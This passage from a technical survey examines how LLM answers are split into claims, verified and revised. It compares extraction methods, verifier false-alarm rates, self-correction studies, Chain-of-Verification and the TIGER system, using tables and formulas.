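Splitting can also hide an error. "Curie won the 1911 Nobel Prize in Chemistry because she named polonium after Poland" is false, since the prize recognised the discovery of polonium and radium. But the sentence splits into two true claims, that she won the prize and that she named the element, so it gets a perfect fact score. Hu and colleagues found real cases. One text stated that France had cancelled the visas of 183 Pakistani citizens and deported 118 because of Imran Khan's criticism of President Macron. The decomposition kept the cancellations and deportations but dropped the cause.

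The corrected version repeats "Due to Imran Khan's criticism" in both claims. This keeps the causal link, but if the link is false, the verifier will flag both claims even though the cancellations and deportations happened. A third claim about the cause alone would locate the error better.

Splitting a response into claims can even change what a claim is about. In an example that Chen and colleagues publish, the response "There are 36 signs in the decan" becomes the claim "Speaker B says there are 36 signs in the decan". This claim is literally true, because Speaker B did say so. The verifier marked it false, apparently because it checked only the statement about the signs, so the splitting mistake did no harm here. But in the paper's notation, the dialogue that the verifier receives includes the response. A more literal verifier could therefore find support there for every claim of this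 form, even when what the speaker said is false.

### How often the splitting goes wrong

Metropolitansky and Larson compared Claimify with three other extraction methods on 396 long answers from Microsoft Copilot, using GPT-4o for all four. They also used GPT-4o to judge whether the answer, in context, implied each claim, and whether the claims covered every checkable detail.

| Method | Claims extracted | Claims that the answer doesn't imply | Checkable details missed |
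|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 12,406 | 1.0% | 12.4% |
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 0.8% | 43.9% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 3.4% | 12.6% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 10.9% | 7.8% |

The table shows a trade-off between inventing claims and missing them. VeriScore extracts the fewest claims and almost never invents one, but it misses nearly half of the details. DnD misses the fewest details but invents more than one claim in ten. The researchers were testing their own system, though their manual checks mostly agreed with GPT-4o's judgments.

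For refinement, omitting a claim is usually worse than adding one that isn't in the answer. A reviser may ignore an added claim, but a false statement that the verifier never checks will probably stay in the answer. At Claimify's omission rate, one checkable detail in eight would go unchecked.

The model that splits a text into claims can also invent a claim that corrects an error in the text. Hu and colleagues give the example of a text that credited Ferdinand Marcos and José Rizal with founding the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. The model wrote instead that the two men did not found them. The verifier would then find only true claims and pass the false text.

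Hu and colleagues sort decomposition errors into four types: missing context, ambiguity, altered meaning and over-splitting, which repeats claims or breaks simple facts into fragments. The FActScore prompt, which aims for the smallest possible claims, over-split far more often than the VeriScore prompt but left out context less often. Hu and colleagues detected these errors with GPT-4o, which agreed with human judgment on 83% of 100 sampled decompositions.

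### Whether splitting improves the verdict

Splitting a claim into parts can expose a false part that the true ones would otherwise hide. *CREDENCE* (2026) tests a verifier based on the model Qwen3-8B with and without this decomposition. If the evidence strongly supports two parts of a claim and contradicts the third, the support can outweigh the contradiction, and the verifier accepts the whole claim. Judging the third part separately exposes the error, but the system must then combine the verdicts correctly. *CREDENCE* describes two rules for this. Under one, a single refuted part refutes the whole claim. The other is a majority vote, which would still accept the claim in this example because two of its three parts are true.

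*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports the same pattern in its own system's errors. When the system failed to split a complex statement, it sometimes accepted the whole statement even though the evidence supported only part of it.

Sansford and colleagues measured the benefit of splitting while keeping the verifier and source document the same. They gave three small fact-checking models either a whole summary or its triples, and rejected the summary if any triple failed. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on correct and incorrect texts, so guessing scores 50%. Splitting raised it by 6.2 points on average. The gains were between 2.5 and 11.1 points on the two datasets with summaries of about 50 to 60 words, but almost zero on summaries of 18 words, which contain little to split. Some of the gain may come simply from the system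 being stricter when it rejects a summary for any failed triple, which helps if the original model was too lenient.

Stronger verifiers benefit less from decomposition. *MiniCheck* (2024) found that decomposing claims made almost no difference to GPT-4's performance and had mixed effects on specialised fact-checking models, while requiring two to four times as much computation.

The comparison by Hu and colleagues covers more kinds of text. They used prompts from VeriScore, WiCE and FActScore to split the texts into claims, then combined the verdicts on the claims into one verdict per text. The table gives balanced accuracy as a percentage. AlignScore is a weaker fact-checking model than MiniCheck. The Wikipedia statements come from a dataset also called WiCE.

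| Text and average length | Verifier | Not split | VeriScore | WiCE | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia statements, 34 tokens | AlignScore | 54.8 | 52.2 | 56.3 | 56.9 |
| Wikipedia statements, 34 tokens | MiniCheck | 80.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 71.1 |
| ChatGPT answers, 67 tokens | MiniCheck | 56.8 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| ChatGPT answers, 67 tokens | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3 | 67.3 | 64.4 | 57.9 |
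| Bing Chat answers, 352 tokens | MiniCheck | 52.2 | 56.9 | 50.5 | 50.7 |
| Bing Chat answers, 352 tokens | GPT-4o-mini | 54.6 | 54.2 | 55.9 | 49.6 |

No prompt helped in every case, and FActScore's very small claims usually gave the worst results. On the Bing Chat answers, every method performed close to chance. The evidence also varied in the comparison, because the system searched once for an unsplit text but separately for each claim.

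Hu and colleagues explain the pattern as a trade-off. Let $A(k)$ be the verifier's accuracy on a text of complexity $k$, $k_o$ the complexity of the original text and $k_d$ that of its claims. If $e_r$ is the chance that a single search misleads the verifier, and $E$ is the combined error from splitting and from many searches, the net gain from decomposition is

$$A(k_d)(1-E) - A(k_o)(1-e_r).$$

They did not measure $E$ or $e_r$, so the numbers in this example are invented. If $e_r = 0.05$ and $E = 0.15$, a weak verifier whose accuracy rises from 0.60 on whole texts to 0.80 on claims gains 11 points from splitting, while a strong verifier whose accuracy rises from 0.85 to 0.90 loses about 4 points.

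Work on numerical claims fits this account. *QuanTemp* (2024), a benchmark of numerical claims, reports that small classifiers scored 31.6% higher in macro F1, a measure of accuracy across categories, when they worked with decomposed claims. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) used a language model that reasons before it answers, and found that decomposition lowered performance. Some sub-questions concerned side issues and misdirected the model's reasoning. Sampling several lines of reasoning already covered the different aspects of a claim, so splitting it added little.

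In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) split 399 complex rumours from Twitter into 1,169 smaller claims and had annotators mark the sentences in news articles that settled each one. Splitting improved Qwen3-14B's verdicts on the rumours only when each smaller claim came with its own evidence. When the prompt repeated all the evidence after every claim, splitting did not help and often made the results worse, including on two other datasets.

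The main version of this experiment also gave the model the correct label for every small claim, so its result is an upper limit on what splitting could achieve in a working system. Some of the improvement may also come from cleaner evidence, since people selected the matched evidence by hand. Still, the result suggests that a system should search separately for each claim, as Chen and colleagues do, rather than use the same documents to check every claim.

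Zhang's comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of splitting. Whole-answer judges were better at detecting omissions, while claim-splitting judges were slightly better at detecting misconceptions. All the judges used the same model, the same reference and equally detailed instructions, and each ran in a single call. The claim-splitting judges used 8 to 28 fewer tokens on the misconceptions, so their small advantage there did not come from writing more. The whole-answer judges stayed ahead on omissions in smaller tests that capped output at the same length for both. They also stayed ahead when the claim-splitting prompt explicitly asked about completeness.

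All of these studies score one verdict on a whole text, whereas a reviser uses the labels on the separate claims. Combining many labels into one verdict adds errors. If a verifier wrongly rejected 5% of true claims, and a single rejected claim failed the answer, it would fail 34% of flawless answers with eight claims and 95% of those with 58. Hu and colleagues used a more lenient rule, but when GPT-4o-mini judged the Bing Chat answers split into FActScore's small pieces, the share of correct answers it accepted still fell from 84% to 17%. A reviser doesn't need the combined verdict, but it still receives every true claim that was wrongly rejected.

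The claim size that gives the most accurate verdict on a whole text can be too large for locating an error. Hu and colleagues made texts of one to nine sentences from Bing Chat answers and had GPT-4o split each text into a fixed number of claims. For single sentences, the F1 score fell from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine claims. For texts of nine sentences, it rose from 0.62 to 0.73 with six claims and fell back to 0.62 with nine. At every length, the best number of claims was no higher than the number of sentences. By that rule, the Curie answer should be split into at most five pieces, which could leave the true and false claims about Irène in the same piece.

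One response is to adapt the splitting to the text. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) argues that fixed prompts work poorly on texts that vary in factual density, and it trains a small model to control how finely to split. Hu and colleagues used a simpler method, asking GPT-4o to review a finished list of claims, fix any errors and leave the text unsplit if it was already clear. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, this raised the balanced accuracy of the FActScore prompt on ChatGPT answers from 57.9% to 67.0%, slightly above the 65.3% for unsplit text.

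For the Curie answer, such a system could leave "Curie died in 1944" unsplit and split the sentence about Irène. It should decide which sentences to split before it checks any of them. If it checked whole sentences first and split only those that failed, the sentence about Irène might pass because she did win a Nobel Prize, and the error about physics would remain.

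## How each claim is checked, and how often the check is wrong

After an answer is split into claims, the verifier labels each one. Whether the labels are reliable enough for step 3 depends on where the verifier gets its information and on how many of the claims are false.

### Where a label comes from

The verifier can look up a claim, ask a model about it several times and check whether the answers agree, or ask the model once and accept its answer.

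Looking a claim up is the only check that brings in new information, but its weak point is the search. A verifier that chooses "Refutes" rather than "Not Enough Information" when the search finds nothing will flag many true claims. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) tests ways of tracing the numbers in papers by AI research agents to the evidence for them. Its strict checking program confirmed only about a third of the traceable numbers.

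Language models also wrongly flag genuine references. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested them on reference-list entries, some genuine and some with invented or altered details. Working from memory, GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41% of the genuine entries. When it could search publication databases, it caught more of the bad entries but wrongly flagged 48% of the genuine ones, because it tended to flag an entry as soon as one search found no match.

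Checking for agreement relies on models repeating what they know and varying what they make up. Liu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Object Hallucinations with Verified Atomic Confidence Estimation*, describe a system of this kind, called TACO, for answers about pictures. TACO turns each claim into a yes-or-no question, paraphrases the question in $n$ ways and takes the majority reply $\bar{a}$. It paraphrases because asking the same yes-or-no question again produces too little variation. Its agreement score is the share of replies $\hat{a}_i$ that match the majority:

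$$C_{\text{agree}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\{\hat{a}_i=\bar{a}\}.$$

A weighted version multiplies each matching reply by the probability $\hat{p}_i$ that the model gave it:

$$C_{\text{weighted}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\{\hat{a}_i=\bar{a}\}\,\hat{p}_i.$$

If all five replies are "yes" but the model gave each a probability of only 0.6, the agreement score is 1 and the weighted score is 0.6. On the hardest questions about whether an object appears in a picture, LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy rose from 79.6% to 83.5% with the agreement score and to 84.9% with the weighted score. CogVLM2, a stronger model, gained at most 0.8 points on these questions and lost between 1.1 and 2.4 points on the easiest ones.

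Checking whether a model's answers agree can't reveal an error that the model makes every time. If a model has learned that Curie died in 1944, it will give that wrong date for all five paraphrases of the question, and the claim will get a perfect agreement score.

The check that takes the least computation is to rely on the model's own confidence. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval* (Haque, Mehdi and colleagues, 2026) uses this check to decide when to search. The system answers from memory, splits the answer into claims and rates its confidence in them. If the rating reaches a threshold, such as 70, the user gets that answer. Otherwise the system searches trusted sources and then the open web, writes a new answer and checks its claims against what it found. This saves searches, but it lets through false claims that the model is confident in. The system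 also persistently answered questions with false premises when it should have rejected them.

### Whether a model can find its own errors

Researchers have disagreed since 2023 about how useful a model's own judgement is without outside information. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) showed that some early successes depended on experimenters using the correct answers to stop the refinement loop as soon as the model was right, so later rounds could never change a right answer to a wrong one. The table gives accuracy as a percentage, with and without this use of the correct answers.

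| Model and task | First answer | Stopped when right | One round, no help |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 |

Huang and colleagues also re-examined a Self-Refine task in which the text had to meet set requirements. The feedback prompt had explained the task better than the original prompt. When they put the fuller instructions into the original prompt, the first answer scored 81.8 and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1. On school mathematics problems, a majority vote over nine separate answers reached 88.2%, while copies of the model that criticised each other's answers reached 83.0% with the same number of answers. This result favours agreement among separate answers over self-criticism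 as a source of labels, at least for problems with one right answer.

A survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), concluded that self-correction works when reliable outside feedback is available. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found gains even without outside information, though the gains with it were steadier.

The results from 2026 depend heavily on the task. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models and found the largest gains on logic puzzles whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. On these puzzles, self-correction removed 66% of the errors on average, and no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong. On very hard expert questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 10.6% of its answers from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong. Only 34% of its answers had been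 right at first, so it lost about 27% of its right answers.

Tianzhu Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, ran a similar test on 29 open models. A second look lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on yes-or-no reading questions and in 10 of 28 on school mathematics. If $A$ is the accuracy of the first answers, $R$ the share of wrong answers that the model corrects and $H$ the share of right answers that it spoils, the change in accuracy is

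$$\Delta = (1-A)R - AH,$$

which is positive only if

$$A < \frac{R}{R+H}.$$

On the reading questions, Llama-3.1-70B corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers and changed only 5.4% of its right answers to wrong ones. By the formula, these rates raise accuracy only if it starts below 87%. The model started at 89%, so it lost about a point. The same formula applies to the claims in an answer, with $A$ as the share that are true, so a careless check can do more damage to a better draft.

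Better models may also make errors that are harder for them to detect. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that weaker models corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one. It suggests this is because strong models' remaining errors are "deeper".

The 2023 claim that language models cannot correct themselves was too strong, but the explanation for it has held up. Self-correction works where checking is easier than answering, and a remembered fact often gives the model little to check. The model can recompute a sum or test a solution to a logic puzzle, but rereading the false claim "Curie died in 1944" does not reveal the right year. Checking a remembered fact helps only if the model can recall it better than it did while writing the answer.

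### Keeping the draft out of the check

Chain-of-Verification tries to get that better recall. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, use one model for four steps:

1. It drafts an answer.
2. It writes questions that would test the facts in the draft, such as "When did Marie Curie die?"
3. It answers those questions from memory.
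4. It rewrites the draft in light of the answers.

The model is more likely to answer 1944 when asked what year Curie died if the prompt includes a draft that says "Curie died in 1944". Dhuliawala and colleagues therefore compared several ways of doing the third step. In the joint form, the model writes the questions and answers them in a single prompt that includes the draft. In the factored form, the model answers each question in a separate prompt that contains neither the draft nor the other answers. The factor+revise form adds another prompt for each question, in which the model compares the answer with the draft and states whether they conflict.

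The table gives their results for biographies by Llama 65B. The last two columns multiply the averages, so they are approximate.

| Method | Share of claims supported | Claims per biography | Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 55.9% | 16.6 | 9.3 | 7.3 |
| Joint | 60.8% | 12.8 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Factored | 63.7% | 11.7 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Factor+revise | 71.4% | 12.3 | 8.8 | 3.5 |

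Hiding the draft added 2.9 points, and the explicit comparison added another 7.7. The model has to see the draft again for that comparison, but by then it has already given an answer. The number of supported claims fell slightly, so the rise in their share comes from removing false claims.

The loss of true claims was larger on lists. When the model was asked for politicians born in a given city, only about 17% of the names it gave were correct, yet it answered about 70% of the separate questions about those people correctly. The best form of the method for this task cut the average number of wrong names per list from 2.95 to 0.68 (77%), but it also cut the number of correct names from 0.59 to 0.38 (36%).

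A question that repeats the draft's claim, such as "Did Marie Curie die in 1944?", can bias the answer. Dhuliawala and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT tended to agree with such questions whether or not the claim was true. On a harder set of lists, the factored form reached a precision of 0.22 with open questions and 0.19 with yes-or-no questions. TACO has this weakness by design, because it phrases every claim as a question to which "yes" confirms the claim.

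### TIGER: separate readings of the input and the output

*Self-Correction Can Amplify Hallucinations* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to text about pictures, sound and video. Its system, TIGER, first has the model list the facts in the picture as triples, then write a caption. A separate prompt, which doesn't include the picture, extracts the facts in the caption. Neither list can influence the other, so if the model imagines a boat while writing the caption, that can't cause it to list a boat among the facts in the picture.

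Ordinary software then compares the two lists. For each caption fact $f$, the support $s(f)$ measures how closely its wording matches the best-matching picture fact. The conflict $c(f)$ is high when a picture fact has the same subject and relation but a different object. The risk combines them:

$$r(f) = (1 - s(f)) + \lambda\, c(f).$$

The conflict term matters because a contradiction can look like a close match. Suppose the caption mentions three trucks and the picture shows two. The triples (trucks, count, 3) and (trucks, count, 2) agree in two of three places, so the support might be 0.8. Without the conflict term, the risk would then be 0.2. With a conflict of 0.6 and $\lambda = 0.5$, the setting for captions, the risk rises to 0.5.

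The list of picture facts may be incomplete, so TIGER also lets facts about the same thing support each other. A fact one link away passes on 70% of its support. This prevents some false alarms but can protect false claims. If the picture list includes a truck, an invented detail about that truck can get up to 0.7 support from the truck's existence alone. Its risk is then about 0.3 unless something contradicts it, and TIGER stops repairing once every risk is below 0.3. Sharing support still helped on balance, since removing it raised the hallucination rate on captions from 0.050 to 0.063.

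In each round, TIGER gives the riskiest 20% of the caption facts to the model, which looks at the picture again and corrects, keeps or removes each one. The system then lists the facts in the new caption and repeats the process, up to five times. Zhao and colleagues prove a bound on the total risk $R^{(T)}$ after $T$ rounds:

$$\mathbb{E}[R^{(T)}] \le (1-\alpha\varepsilon)^T R^{(0)} + \frac{\beta+\xi}{\alpha\varepsilon}.$$

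Here $\alpha$ is the share of facts selected in each round, $\varepsilon$ is the minimum fraction by which a repair is expected to lower a fact's risk, $\beta$ is the risk that repairs add elsewhere, and $\xi$ is the effect of mistakes in listing the facts. If $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the first term falls to 59% of the original risk after five rounds. The second term stays at ten times the damage per round, regardless of the number of rounds. The proof assumes that repairs lower the risk of the selected facts, and it bounds TIGER's own risk score rather than the number of false claims.

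Zhao and colleagues tested which parts of TIGER's design matter by comparing four versions on captions for 1,000 photographs: no repair, joint feedback from a model that sees both picture and caption, feedback from separate lists of facts, and full TIGER with its risk ranking. The table gives the hallucination rate, which is the share of captions that mention an object not in the picture.

| Model | No repair | Joint feedback | Separate lists | With risk ranking |
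|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 0.070 | 0.080 | about 0.070 | 0.050 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.120 | 0.120 | 0.100 | 0.050 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.030 | 0.017 | 0.015 | 0.010 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.080 | 0.105 | 0.051 | 0.050 |

For Qwen, the main model in the study, the rise from 0.070 to 0.080 means ten more captions in a thousand. Results varied by about 0.008 between repeated runs, so the rise is weak evidence that joint feedback does harm. Joint feedback made Claude Haiku 4.5 worse, left GPT-5.5 unchanged and helped Gemini 3.5 Flash. Self-correction "can" amplify hallucinations, as the paper's title says, but it often doesn't.

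The comparison between joint feedback and separate lists is more consistent, with separate lists giving a lower rate on all four models, although the difference for Gemini is tiny. Ranking by risk then made a large difference for GPT-5.5 and almost none for Claude Haiku 4.5.

Zhao and colleagues also looked for the mechanism. They chose pictures that contain a cue, such as a beach, but not an object that often goes with it, such as an umbrella. Joint feedback mentioned the absent object in 5.0% of cases, separate lists in 4.0% and TIGER's ranked facts in 2.0%. This fits their account, but TIGER's feedback is only a short list of suspicious facts, so it has less room to mention any object. When it does mention the absent object, it correctly flags it as suspicious.

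TIGER is slow, taking 199 seconds per caption compared with 38.5 seconds without repair. With three rounds instead of five, it took 133 seconds and had a hallucination rate of 0.055.

The setting also favours it, since a photograph contains all the evidence about what is in it. A question about Marie Curie comes with no such input, so a text version would have to build its list of facts from search results, with the gaps described above. In the closest test to that, TIGER used news, social media posts and images from five disasters. It raised the average precision of situation reports from 0.65 to 0.96 and recall from 0.60 to 0.65, but it was given this noisy evidence and did not have to find it.

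### How many flags are right

Even an accurate verifier can produce mostly wrong flags. Suppose it catches 80% of false claims and wrongly flags 10% of true ones. If $q$ is the share of claims that are false, $c$ the catch rate and $a$ the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{qc}{qc + (1-q)a}.$$

In the Curie answer, two of the eight claims are false. On average, the verifier flags 1.6 of the false claims and 0.6 of the six true ones, so 73% of its flags are right. If only 5% of claims are false, true claims outnumber false ones by 19 to 1, and only 30% of the flags are right. That 5% is close to the 4.5% error rate that OpenAI measured for gpt-5-thinking in ordinary conversations. For the model's biographies with web access, the error rate was 1%, and at that rate fewer than 8% of the flags are right.

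A wholly true answer has nothing to catch, so every flag is a false alarm. If the verifier's mistakes are independent, an eight-claim answer gets at least one with probability

$$1 - 0.9^8 \approx 0.57.$$

In practice the mistakes probably cluster, for example when one failed search affects several claims. False alarms would then occur in fewer answers, with more in each.

### Error rates of current verifiers

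The 80% and 10% are invented, but measured rates are often no better. *HALLMARK* and *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) report both rates for many models. The latter tests whether models can tell that a legal source doesn't support the statement citing it. The table repeats the calculation with their figures, again assuming independent mistakes.

| Verifier and task | False items caught | True items flagged | Flags right if 25% are false | Flags right if 5% are false | Eight true items get a false alarm |
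|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 80% | 10% | 73% | 30% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, references from memory | 47.6% | 5.0% | 76% | 33% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, references from memory | 90.6% | 15.4% | 66% | 24% | 74% |
| GPT-5.1, references with searches | 96.7% | 47.8% | 40% | 10% | 99% |
| Lookup program, then Claude Sonnet 4.6, references | 99.0% | 3.7% | 90% | 58% | 26% |
| GPT-5.4, legal citations, easier set | 82.0% | 14.4% | 65% | 23% | 71% |
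| GPT-5.4, legal citations, harder set | 59.8% | 13.1% | 60% | 19% | 67% |

When errors are rare, the false-alarm rate matters more than the catch rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro misses more than half of the bad references, while Claude Opus 4.7 misses fewer than one in ten, but a larger share of Gemini's flags are correct. The combined system does best because a program looks up each reference and passes only the uncertain ones to the language model. However, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger developed that program alongside the benchmark, so they treat its result as an upper limit.

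References and legal citations are unusual claims, so the rates may differ for biographies or medical answers. LLM-AggreFact is a broader test, a collection of datasets in which people labelled whether a document supports a claim. The verifier in *GauntletScore* (2026), described in the paper's title as matching the best published checkers, has a balanced accuracy of 79.5%, ranging from 60% to 91% across datasets. *HalluGuard* (2025) reports 77.6% for the general-purpose model Qwen3-32B, only about two points lower. If the GauntletScore verifier were wrong equally often on true and false claims, and 5% of claims were false, only 17% of the claims it flagged would actually be false. It would also flag at least one claim in 84% of wholly true eight-claim answers. Some of its apparent mistakes may be errors in the human labels, given how often single annotators are wrong.

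The newest models can do much better when they have good evidence. In *Beyond fabrication*, Claude Opus 5.5 was given the same evidence as the human annotators and accepted 97% of the traceable numbers, a false-alarm rate of 3%. However, 11 of the 102 numbers it accepted were not traceable. At a 3% false-alarm rate, 22% of wholly true eight-claim answers would get at least one false alarm. If 5% of claims were false, only 64% of the model's flags would be right, even if it caught every false claim.

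Newer models can raise more false alarms than older ones. In *FinVerBench* (2026), a test on financial statements, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and five other models flagged all 43 correct statements as wrong. The older Claude Sonnet 4 flagged none of them and still caught all 62 errors. A different prompt might change these results, which is also a reason to measure a verifier's false alarms before relying on it.

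Developers can also adjust how much evidence a verifier demands. *FactReview* (2026) describes a system that checks the claims in research papers. Its rate of wrongly labelling claims as supported was 6.8% at the normal setting and 10.4% at a more lenient one, though the lenient setting left fewer claims unverified. For refinement, leaving a doubtful claim unverified is usually safer than flagging it, provided that the reviser does not change unverified claims.

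Two verifiers can disagree sharply about the same text. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) checked 2,000 claims by Reddit Answers, a tool that answers questions from Reddit comments. The fact-checking model MiniCheck found 28.8% of the claims unsupported, while a language model acting as judge found 11.0% unsupported. Both flagged the same 8.7%. A reviser using MiniCheck would therefore get more than twice as many flags as one using the judge, and nobody knows which verifier is more accurate.

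One remedy is to flag a claim only when two verifiers both reject it. If two verifiers like the invented one made independent mistakes, they would flag only 64% of false claims, but also only 1% of true ones. With 5% of claims false, 77% of flagged claims would be false instead of 30%, and only 8% of entirely true eight-claim answers would have any claim flagged. Real verifiers often share training data and search results, so the gain would be smaller.

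## From labelled claims to a revised answer

Step 4 of the argument is that a reviser can use the labels to fix the false claims and leave the true ones alone. A reviser can be good at one of these tasks and poor at the other.

### What to do with a flagged claim

Suppose the verifier has correctly flagged both false claims in the Curie answer. The reviser can replace each claim, delete it, make it less specific or leave it in with a warning.

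| | Irène's prize was in physics | Curie died in 1944 |
|---|---|---|
| Replace | "Her daughter Irène also won a Nobel Prize, in chemistry." | "Curie died in 1934." |
| Delete | "Her daughter Irène also won a Nobel Prize." | The sentence disappears |
| Make less specific | "Her daughter Irène also won a Nobel Prize, in a science." | "Curie died in the first half of the twentieth century." |
| Warn | "Her daughter Irène also won a Nobel Prize, in physics (sources disagree)." | "Curie died in 1944 (unconfirmed)." |

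Replacing a false claim gives the best answer, but the reviser needs to know the right fact. Deleting the claim doesn't require that knowledge, but it leaves the reader without a date for Curie's death. Making the claim vaguer helps only if the new version is true, and "Curie died in the 1940s" would still be false. Adding a warning leaves the false claim in the answer and relies on the reader to heed the warning.

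The options also differ in how much harm they do when the verifier flags a true claim. If it flags Curie's birthplace, replacing Warsaw puts a false city in the answer and deleting it loses a fact, but the vaguer "born in what is now Poland" is still true. When few claims are false, wrong flags can outnumber correct ones. It therefore makes sense to replace a claim only when the evidence supplies the right fact, and to use a milder option otherwise.

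### Editing a passage or rewriting the answer

A system can apply these changes in two ways. It can find the words behind each flagged claim and edit only those, changing "physics" to "chemistry" and "1944" to "1934", which leaves the wording of the other six claims unchanged. Or it can prompt a model with the question, the answer and the labels to rewrite the whole answer. The result may read more smoothly, but the model has to reproduce every true claim and can lose some.

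Editing can make an answer inconsistent, because one claim can depend on another. Suppose the answer had ended "Curie died in 1944, aged 76." Correcting only the year would give "Curie died in 1934, aged 76," but she was born in 1867 and died at 66. The verifier may not have checked the age, since even careful extraction methods miss some details. A model that rewrites the whole sentence could detect the conflict.

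In the version of the answer that names Ève instead of Irène, correcting one claim similarly requires editing another. If the reviser deletes the false claim that Ève won a Nobel Prize, it must also delete the prize's field. If it changes Ève to Irène, the first claim becomes true but "in physics" is still wrong. Either way, the system should check the edited passage again.

*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) used a small error detector to flag suspicious steps in school mathematics solutions, then had the model redo only those steps. These local edits were cautious. The model left unchanged every correct step that the detector had wrongly flagged, so the false alarms did no harm, but it corrected at most 11.8% of the real errors.

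### Fixing an error at a known location

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested fixing errors separately from finding them. They collected step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 wrote for five kinds of puzzle and marked the first wrong step in each solution. PaLM 2 then rewrote that step, with some randomness so that it would differ, and continued from there. For comparison, the researchers also restarted solutions from a randomly chosen step.

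| Puzzle | Wrong answers fixed: true location | Wrong answers fixed: random location | Right answers spoiled: true location | Right answers spoiled: random location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% | 15.6% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% | 13.3% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0% | 8.9% |
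| Matching brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% | 15.9% |

Giving the model the true location of the error made it 1.7 to 3.5 times as likely to fix a wrong answer, but most wrong answers stayed wrong. Right answers could become wrong, because a solution can contain a wrong step and still reach the right answer. The figures for right answers are rough, since four of the five puzzles had only 45 right answers each.

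The net effect depends on how good the first answers are, as with self-correction in general. Tyen and colleagues calculate that on the shuffled objects, repairing answers at the true location of the error would raise an initial accuracy of 50% to 68.6% but lower one of 99% to 92.8%. When they simulated imperfect error finders, the gains exceeded the losses on most puzzles once the finder was right 60% to 70% of the time. GPT-4, the best finder they tested, was right 52.9% of the time.

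Dividing the text into units may help the reviser as well as the verifier. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models that learned their solution was wrong had to find the error themselves and resume from just before it. They succeeded more often when they had written the solution as a chain of separate thoughts than when they had written it as continuous text.

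Reasoning steps are a favourable case because the model can recompute them. For a remembered fact, a closer test is to tell the model only that its answer is wrong. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reflection or Re-Generation?* with four-option mathematical questions. Since each answer is a single choice, there is no doubt about where the error is. A model that ruled out its first choice and guessed among the other three would be right 33.3% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 recovered 41.3% of its wrong answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37.2%, while GPT-4o did no better than guessing at 33.4%. Mistral Large and Llama-3.1-405B recovered only about 17%, which Tao and colleagues attribute to confidence in the wrong answer.

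If a reviser is given only the information that "Curie died in 1944" is false, it has no short list of other years to choose from. The label "Refutes" should therefore come with the evidence behind it.

The same experiment gave a much better result for true claims. When the models were told that their answer was right, they kept it in 97% to 99.9% of cases. This suggests that a reviser should receive the "Supports" labels as well as a list of errors.

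Models revise their answers far better when the feedback describes what is wrong. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,000 hard problems in 11 fields and checked each answer against a list of about ten requirements. When the feedback listed the requirements that an answer had failed, most large models scored above 90% within five turns, and Claude Opus 4.1 reached 98.4%. Without that list, the strongest models barely improved, and GPT-5 scored 29.1%. Small models gained much less from the list. The comparison somewhat overstates the value of telling a model where its answer fails, because Lee and colleagues wrote most checklists from reference answers, so a failed requirement can reveal part of the right answer.

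Newer models also find many errors without feedback, at least when the errors are not their own. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had a model plant errors in 500 answers by OpenAI's o3, for example by swapping a name or reversing a cause and its effect. Gemini 3 Flash repaired 95.6% of the errors with feedback from a simulated user and 86.3% without it. For Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, the figures were 77.9% and 42.7%. Planted errors are probably easier for a model to spot than its own, because it has no existing tendency to treat them as true.

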